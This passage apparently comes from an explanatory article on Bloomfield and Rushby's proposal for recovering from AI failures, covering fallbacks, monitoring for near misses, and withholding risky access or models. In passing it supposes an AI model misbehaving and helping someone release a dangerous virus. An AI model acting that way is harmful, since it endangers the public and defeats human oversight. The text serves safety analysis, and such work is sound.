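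Recovering from failure is a good strategy when some failures are acceptable, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it does not directly apply to risks that are irreversible or threaten humanity's survival. Paper forms would keep a hospital running after its agent failed, but they would not contain a dangerous virus that a model had helped someone release. People have to intervene before a system is able to cause such harms, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the same monitoring technology to detect near misses early.

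The six questions can still inform that earlier decision. If a developer cannot name a fallback that would work against its own model, it has a reason to withhold the access that would make a failure catastrophic, or to withhold the model itself. That reason still holds if the developer says the model is very unlikely to misbehave, because people would need the fallback if the developer were wrong.
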